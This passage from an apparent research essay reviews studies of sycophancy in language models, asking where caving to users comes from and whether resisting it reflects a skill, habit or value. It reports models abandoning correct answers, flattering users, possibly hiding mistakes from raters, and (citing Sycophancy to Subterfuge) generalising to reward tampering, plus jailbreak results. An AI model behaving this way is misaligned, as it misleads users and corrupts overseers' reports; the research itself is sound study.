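Yao and colleagues read only the letter a model chose, without letting it reason, and their main models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their result for base models also conflicts with other findings. They cite Genadi and colleagues, who found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers under a bare challenge. Yang and colleagues found a rate of 59% in the base model for Tülu 3, one of the three that Yao and colleagues measured. The rebuttals probably explain much of that difference, since an argument or a citation, unlike "Are you sure?", gives a base model something to follow.

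Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also place the origin of the behaviour after pre-training. They added misleading cues to questions, such as a user's suggested answer or a false earlier reply. Four of five base models gave way on 0.2 to 4% as many questions as their finished versions did. These figures compare the number of correct answers lost, so a base model that first got fewer questions right had fewer to lose.

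Gupta and colleagues found one exception, Qwen2.5, whose base model gave way more often than the finished model. Its developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pre-training text and write some of it, so even a base model may have learned from assistants. Gupta and colleagues could not test whether this explained the exception.

### Preference training without approval

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a large effect from preference training. They disputed OLMo 3's correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using 11 objections of varying force. The model gave up its correct answer in 12% of cases after instruction tuning and 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 percentage points at the same stage, but from a much higher starting rate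 and with rebuttals that included arguments.

Nobody had rewarded the model for agreeing. It was trained with direct preference optimisation, a common method that makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate preference model. For nearly half of the 260,000 training pairs, the developers took the preferred reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a very small model of the same family. Only 11 examples in the set contained a factual correction by the user, and the model did not give way in any of them.

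The large Qwen model, however, caved 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on just the pairs from these two models, it caved on 35% of questions. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred, it caved on 0.6%. Across 15 versions trained with different pairs of source models, the logarithm of the ratio between the source models' cave rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the new model caved.

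Training on only the preferred replies, without the rejected ones for comparison, produced less than half of the increase. The new model seems to have learned a habit from the contrast between its two sources, even though no single example showed that habit. Removing the most suspicious examples had little effect, which suggests that the signal was spread across the data.

These results also help explain why the studies disagree about preference training. Tülu 3's developers had an AI judge choose among replies from many models, and Tülu 3's cave rate fell slightly during preference training. When Blank and colleagues replaced that data with replies from the large and small Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. The choice of data seems to matter more than the training stage.

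### Whether the origin matters

The fifth premise claims both that caving does not come from missing knowledge and that training rewarded approval. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Yao and colleagues found models giving up correct answers they had held by a wide margin, and Blank and colleagues changed how often a model caved by swapping labels, without adding any facts. Reward for approval is a plausible cause in some assistants, but it cannot be the whole explanation when caving appears during instruction tuning or spreads through pairs that nobody chose for agreeableness.

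The argument for calling caving an alignment failure depends only on the claim about knowledge. Suppose a base model has learned from online discussions that people who are contradicted often back down. When it continues such a discussion by having the person back down, it is predicting text well, which is all its developers trained it to do at that stage. If the developers then release it as an assistant that should report its own assessment, the habit conflicts with what they intend. That conflict makes the habit an alignment failure, even though no rater rewarded it.

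An assistant that gives up correct answers when users disagree is biased towards the user's view, whether it learned this from ratings or by copying. A developer who corrected every biased rating would still have to deal with habits the assistant had copied from examples in its instruction data, or from the models that supplied its preferred replies.

The reason a model abandons correct answers also affects what other behaviour to expect from it. If it does so because training rewarded approval, it may have learned other ways to please raters, such as hiding mistakes where they are unlikely to check. If it copied the habit from another model, there is less reason to expect these other behaviours unless that model also had them. Caving alone is therefore weak evidence that an assistant seeks approval in general, even when it is clear evidence that the assistant does not behave as its developers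 intended.

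## A value or a narrow skill

The sixth premise is that caving reflects a disposition that could also operate in more serious situations. A model that gives up an answer it reliably knows must have some disposition to give way, but that disposition may be narrow. If the model caves only when someone types "Are you sure?", that would reveal little about how it reports on its own work. A model might also keep its correct answers for reasons that have nothing to do with honesty.

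### A program that never gives way

A program could store a thousand questions with their correct answers, print the answer to the user's question, and print it again whatever the user says next. If the stored answer is Jupiter, the program prints "Jupiter" after "I don't think that's right", after a threat and after a page of astronomical data. Its cave rate is zero, but nobody would say that it values honesty or anything else.

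This program meets the working definitions of belief and honesty. It consistently answers Jupiter when nothing pushes it towards another answer, so it counts as believing that answer, and what it prints matches the belief. A critic can fairly conclude that a low cave rate by itself is no evidence of a value.

Other tests would expose the program. If one of its stored answers were wrong, no evidence could correct it. It couldn't answer a question missing from its list, such as whether it had made a mistake in an earlier task. It also never gives up a reward to tell the truth, because it can only print what it has stored.

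A language model could keep a correct answer through skill, habit or a value. If it is a skill, the model keeps its answer because it correctly judges that an objection given without reasons is weak evidence. More capable models should then give in less often and accept good corrections more often, since they are generally better at weighing evidence.

If keeping a correct answer is a habit, training has taught the model how to respond to certain phrases, such as "Are you sure?" Whether the model resists should then depend on the wording of the objection and have little to do with its general ability. A model trained to resist one kind of objection might still give in to another, or flatter the user in the next sentence.

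A value here means a disposition to report one's own assessment that carries over to new pressures and higher stakes. It doesn't require feelings or an inner commitment. A model with this disposition should keep its answer when the pressure takes an unfamiliar form, and it should also admit mistakes that nobody has noticed. It might still sometimes give up a correct answer if it is gullible, because the user can change its assessment and it will then sincerely report the new one.

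### Whether more capable models give way less

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a way to check whether a safety benchmark merely tracks general capability. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They argue that if larger models automatically score better on a benchmark, a better score shows little about work aimed specifically at safety.

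They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between models:

capability of model i = Σ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on test j, and wⱼ is the weight the method gives that test. This single capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' test scores. The last step was to rank the models by capability and by safety benchmark score, then use Spearman's coefficient to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

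The coefficient was 82.2% for a test of whether models recognise everyday moral norms and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. Both benchmarks were mostly measuring capability. The coefficient was −66.8% for a test of how often a model repeats the answer its user prefers, scored so that a higher number meant less sycophancy. The more capable models of the time were therefore usually more sycophantic.

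Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low, so the sycophancy test passes their check at −66.8%. But that figure means sycophancy was fairly strongly related to capability, in the opposite direction to the one the skill reading predicts.

That result is weaker evidence against the skill reading than it looks, because repeating a user's opinion can take ability. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that Google's larger PaLM models matched users' views on politics, philosophy and language research more often than smaller ones did. They suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion. A model doesn't have to work this out when a user says "I don't think that's right", so the trend may not apply to caving.

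Newer comparisons don't show the steady improvement that the skill reading predicts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, released eleven months later. The later model scored 91.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 62.1%, but the two models' average sycophancy scores were almost identical, at 1.43 and 1.42. In the generation between them, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model.

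*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted sycophancy against release date for a range of models and found no significant trend since 2024. It measured how far models supported people's decisions, so it is better evidence about social sycophancy than about whether models keep correct answers.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave way to false pressure in 18.0% of cases, compared with 13.0% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 was more inclined to accept statements as true before any pressure was applied (92.5%), which left it little room to become more agreeable. A model can therefore look resistant because it agreed too readily from the start. The study covered only six models, and the correlation between this initial tendency and giving way was too weak to show a general pattern.

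Some results favour the skill reading. Hong and colleagues found that larger models and reasoning models conceded less in debates, and Lee found that small models accepted many more good corrections when they had room to reason. General ability probably helps a model check a disputed answer, but it does not reliably make the model keep a correct one. Similarly, models trained with more computation were more accurate on MASK but not more honest.

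If a small change in the prompt stops a model from abandoning correct answers when users disagree, the model must already have had the ability to keep them. Weighing other people's claims could be a special skill that lags behind mathematics and science, as a defender of the skill reading might reply, but a model that lacked this skill should show the fault in every setting.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presents a model with both sides of a topic in separate conversations. For example, one user says cats are better than dogs and another says the reverse. On some topics, Llama 3 8B agreed with both sides an average of 93% of the time when the prompt told it to act as a friend having a casual chat. The rate was 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% when the prompt called the model an expert giving an honest assessment.

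The model did not need new abilities to stop agreeing with everyone. Nearly all of these topics were matters of taste, though, and the model rejected false statements such as "The Earth is flat" even in the casual chat. The result shows how much a setting can affect agreement, but it may not hold when a user objects to a factual answer.

### One name for several behaviours

If keeping a correct answer came from a general value of honest reporting, a model that did it well should also avoid flattery and biased advice. The benchmarks show little sign of this. SycEval, which challenges factual answers with rebuttals, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered. Ye and colleagues point out that ELEPHANT, a benchmark of how models validate people who ask for advice, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. The benchmarks may have used different versions of Gemini, which could explain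 part of the reversal.

Ye and colleagues explain such conflicts with a taxonomy based on two distinctions. A reply can favour the user's position, such as a factual claim or a political opinion, or it can favour the user as a person, by praising their abilities or endorsing their feelings. It can do either openly or subtly, for example through tone or omission. Caving is an open endorsement of a factual position. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 studied behaviour in that category, and only one studied subtle deference to a user's supposed abilities.

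Most research on sycophancy covers only one part of it, and progress on that part does not necessarily extend to the rest. OpenAI reported changing GPT-5 to make it less sycophantic, but the model still did badly on the ELEPHANT benchmark's questions about personal conflicts and advice.

The experts in their survey also disagreed about where sycophancy begins. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when differences between raters have no effect on the scores. It was 0.184 for a single expert and 0.960 for the average of all 106. The second figure follows almost entirely from averaging so many people:

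106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) ≈ 0.96

The averages are stable enough to show that experts as a group consider caving to a user who disagrees a clear case of sycophancy. But two experts chosen at random may differ widely on what counts as sycophancy, and calling several behaviours sycophancy does not show that they have the same cause.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for separate causes of three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They took simple sums and facts that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally, then had a user make a true or false claim about each. To create examples of praise, they added phrases such as "That was such an insightful question" to the replies.

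For each behaviour, they averaged the model's activations over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that did not:

direction = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activations as it writes should make the behaviour more common, and subtracting one should make the behaviour less common. If the three behaviours depended on one mechanism, changing one would also change the others.

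In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, an open model, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular, though they moved somewhat closer again in the last layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The table shows how much each adjustment changed its target behaviour and the other behaviour it affected most, in percentage points averaged over the layers.

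| Model | Behaviour adjusted | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Agreeing with false claims | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 30B | Agreeing with true claims | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreeing with false claims | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreeing with true claims | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

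The adjustments were also selective on harder questions about common misconceptions. Hong and colleagues' benchmark also includes multi-turn conversations in which the user assumes something false. In these, Qwen3 30B first failed to challenge the user about a quarter of a turn earlier with the adjustment for false agreement, and 0.02 of a turn earlier with the adjustment for true agreement.

These results are evidence against the idea that caving and flattery are two signs of one underlying trait. A developer could train a model to keep its answers and find that it still flatters users. But caving may still be more than a habit, since a person with a single value may use different abilities to act on it. Vennemeyer and colleagues also looked only for patterns that a single direction can capture, so the behaviours may share causes that their method can't detect.

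The separation between true and false agreement is also limited because the model already accepted every true claim in the main experiment. An adjustment could leave that agreement intact and still make the model refuse correction when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues tested such corrections in the experiment where they removed a thousand weights, and the two abilities declined together.

### Whether a narrow fix spreads

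Another way to tell a habit from something broader is to train a model against one form of the fault and test it on others. Wei and colleagues did this with four Flan-PaLM models, which Google had made by training PaLM models to follow instructions. They took examples from 17 public collections of language tasks and turned each into a true or false claim, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random, and trained the models to judge the claim correctly whatever the user said.

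The researchers removed claims from the training data that a model had judged wrongly when no opinion was present. If a model can't judge whether a claim is true, training on that claim can't teach it that truth is independent of the user's opinion, and may teach it to answer at random. A model with 62 billion parameters was almost perfect on later tests with this step, but behaved erratically without it.

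One of those tests used false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, although the new training data contained no mathematics. Before the training, the three larger models rejected the sums almost every time when nobody gave an opinion, but usually accepted them when the user agreed with them. After the training, these models rejected the sums whatever the user thought, while the smallest model accepted all of them. The new data also contained no questions of opinion, but on such questions all four models matched the user's view 4.7 to 10 percentage points less often than before.

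The training therefore carried over to new subjects, so it must have changed more than the model's responses to particular claims. But the user applied pressure in nearly the same way in the training examples and the sums. He gave his name, mentioned that he was a professor and said whether he agreed with a claim. A model could learn to disregard opinions presented that way and still give in when someone disputed its answer.

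Consistency training doesn't need an answer key. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions at Google DeepMind. Both pair a plain question with a copy that adds a misleading cue, such as "I like answer A". In one version, the model learns to give the copy the same reply it gave to the plain question. In the other, it learns to produce similar activations for the text the two prompts share.

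Before training, the researchers tested the idea behind the second version by copying activations from the plain question into the one containing the user's wrong suggestion. The small model Gemma 2 2B then avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Both forms of training reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and in the Gemma models, and matching replies did so without lowering accuracy on plain questions.

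The researchers used the same methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer harmful requests. The method of matching replies cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, although the model also refused more harmless requests. They built separate training data for jailbreaks, so the result shows that one method can reduce both faults, but not that a model trained to resist users' opinions also resists jailbreaks.

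*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) provides stronger evidence that the effects of training spread to other situations. It covers nine kinds of misleading influence on a model's reasoning, and training against one of them also reduced the other eight. Learning a response to one particular phrase could not explain this result, so the model seems to have learned something more general, such as ignoring parts of a prompt that are irrelevant to the answer.

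Ignoring such cues is different from valuing honest reports. Consistency training teaches a model to give the answer it would give without the cue, whether or not that answer is correct, and the stored-answer program would meet that standard perfectly without any training. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model could learn to ignore too much, or become consistently unsafe if its answers without the cue were unsafe. Their sycophancy tests put the user's suggestion in the original question, so they don't show what happens when a user disputes an answer the model has already given.

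Buchan shows that a fix for sycophancy can also make a model agree less with correct statements. He took Llama 3 8B's average activations when it disagreed, subtracted its average activations when it agreed, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%, which would count as a success on the usual tests. But agreement with correct factual statements, such as "The Earth is round", also fell by about 14%. With a neutral prompt, an adjustment half as strong cut agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%.

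The adjustment had made the model more disagreeable in general. Vennemeyer and colleagues got a different result, probably because they separated agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones, whereas Buchan derived the direction from all agreement. Buchan tested the full effect in only one small model, but Lee similarly found that a strong adjustment against caving also stopped the model from accepting corrections.

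The evidence from released assistants is broader but less controlled. Ye and colleagues describe Anthropic's analysis of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic reported that new synthetic training data roughly halved sycophancy in conversations about relationships in Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and that the improvement spread to other subjects.

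These are a developer's figures about its own products, and new models differ from old ones in many ways besides one set of training data. The figures also concern advice about people's lives, where there is no set of correct answers to check against. But they suggest that training can affect sycophancy beyond the subject it covers, which would be unexpected if models learned only a habit tied to a few phrases.

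### Whether agreement leads to worse conduct

The broadest version of the sixth premise is that a model that tells users what they want to hear may go on to deceive its overseers in other ways. The usual evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues about reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the process that scores it. According to Ye and colleagues' summary of the paper, models that learned to seek a user's approval in simple interactions could go on to pursue reward more strategically, and standard training against harmful behaviour did not reliably prevent this.

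Rewarding a model for giving in would be unlikely to have such effects if giving in were only a response to being contradicted. The result suggests that a model can learn something more general from easy rewards for agreement, such as doing whatever gets a high score.

The finding applies most directly to models that were rewarded for winning approval during training. It applies less to models that learned to cave from another model's replies, as in Blank and colleagues' experiments. It does not show that every model that caves will tamper with its reward, or how likely any particular model is to do so.

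Effects can also spread in the other direction, from a broad trait to caving. Ye and colleagues report that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users expressed vulnerability. The title of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper adds that such training can reduce accuracy. Warmth is a general way of dealing with people, so caving in these models must be connected to more than how they respond to a particular objection. But that connection need not involve honesty. A developer who made a model colder might lower its cave rate without making it more candid.

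### Why a narrow disposition can matter

Even if the critics are right that keeping a correct answer is only a habit, giving it up when a user disagrees could still be an alignment failure, because developers and users don't intend it. If an assistant tells a nurse the right dose and then withdraws it when she doubts it, that failure matters whether or not the assistant also flatters her or hides its mistakes. The fault is narrow, but it occurs wherever people question answers, which they do in almost every kind of work.

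This reply relies on a broad definition of misalignment that counts any unintended tendency, so an assistant that overuses semicolons is misaligned, though trivially. One objection is that this makes the label too easy to apply. But caving to a user who disagrees is more serious than overusing semicolons, because it makes the reports people use to find a model's other faults less reliable.

A developer can also require a behavior without treating it as evidence of good values. Hospitals require staff to read a prescription back to the doctor who dictated it. Someone who always does this may be conscientious or may just be following the rule, and the patient is safer either way. An assistant that keeps its correct answers out of habit when users disagree also benefits them, as long as it still accepts good corrections.

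A developer who trains a model on thousands of objections until it reliably keeps its correct answers can't claim on that basis that the model is honest. Such a claim would resemble what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing, which is presenting gains in capability as progress in safety, except that here the developer would be overstating the importance of a trained response.

A high cave rate is therefore more informative than a low one. If a model often gives up answers it firmly holds without changing its assessment, it lacks a dependable disposition to report that assessment. A model that never does so might have that disposition, or it might be closer to the stored-answer program.

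### An experiment to separate the readings

To find out which reading is right, researchers could take a model that often gives up correct answers when users disagree and train several copies of it in different ways. One copy would practise judging conflicting documents, with no user taking a side. Another would practise keeping correct answers against a small set of objections, such as "Are you sure?" A third would learn to report its own mistakes and unfinished work accurately in tasks such as programming, without seeing any disputed answers. A control copy would get the same amount of ordinary training.

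The researchers would then give all the copies the same tests. They would use the familiar objections and some unfamiliar ones, such as a low rating, a manager's stated hope or an objection in another language. They would also ask each copy to describe work in which it had made an error that the reviewer missed. In some cases, the copy would lose a reward by admitting the error.

| If keeping a correct answer is mainly | Training that should lower the cave rate most | Where practice with objections should carry over |
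|---|---|---|
| A skill | Judging conflicting documents | Other tasks that require weighing evidence |
| A habit | Practice with similar objections | Almost nowhere |
| A value | Reporting mistakes should help as well | Unfamiliar pressures and reports about the model's own work |

The researchers could measure how far the practice carries over by comparing two falls in the cave rate:

spread = fall under unfamiliar pressure / fall under familiar objections

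Suppose practice with objections cut the rate at which a model abandons correct answers from 40% to 10% when the objections used familiar wording, but only from 40% to 34% when the wording was unfamiliar. The ratio of the second drop to the first would be 6/30, or 0.2, which fits a narrow habit. If the rate on unfamiliar wording fell to 13% instead, the ratio would be 0.9. That would rule out a narrow habit, but the model could still have learned to ignore users altogether.

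*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) helps with this problem by presenting each question in four ways: alone, with a user's unsupported claim, with a document that supports a different answer, and with both the claim and the document. Sycophancy means adopting the user's unsupported answer, and stubbornness means keeping the original answer despite the document. The stored-answer program would get a perfect score for avoiding sycophancy and the worst possible score for stubbornness.

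The existing design pairs questions the model first answered correctly with deliberately false documents, so a model that keeps to the truth counts as stubborn. Although this fairly measures whether a model follows the information it receives, it is a poor test of whether the model should follow it. The new experiment would also need questions that the model consistently gets wrong, paired with accurate documents, so that the researchers could measure the correction rate along with the cave rate.

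The copy trained only to report its own mistakes would give the most informative result. If it also kept answering Jupiter when a user objected, and still changed its answer when a reliable document showed that it was wrong, practice with objections or at judging documents could not explain the improvement. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment on models from several developers, because a disposition that generalizes in one model may stay narrow in another with different training.
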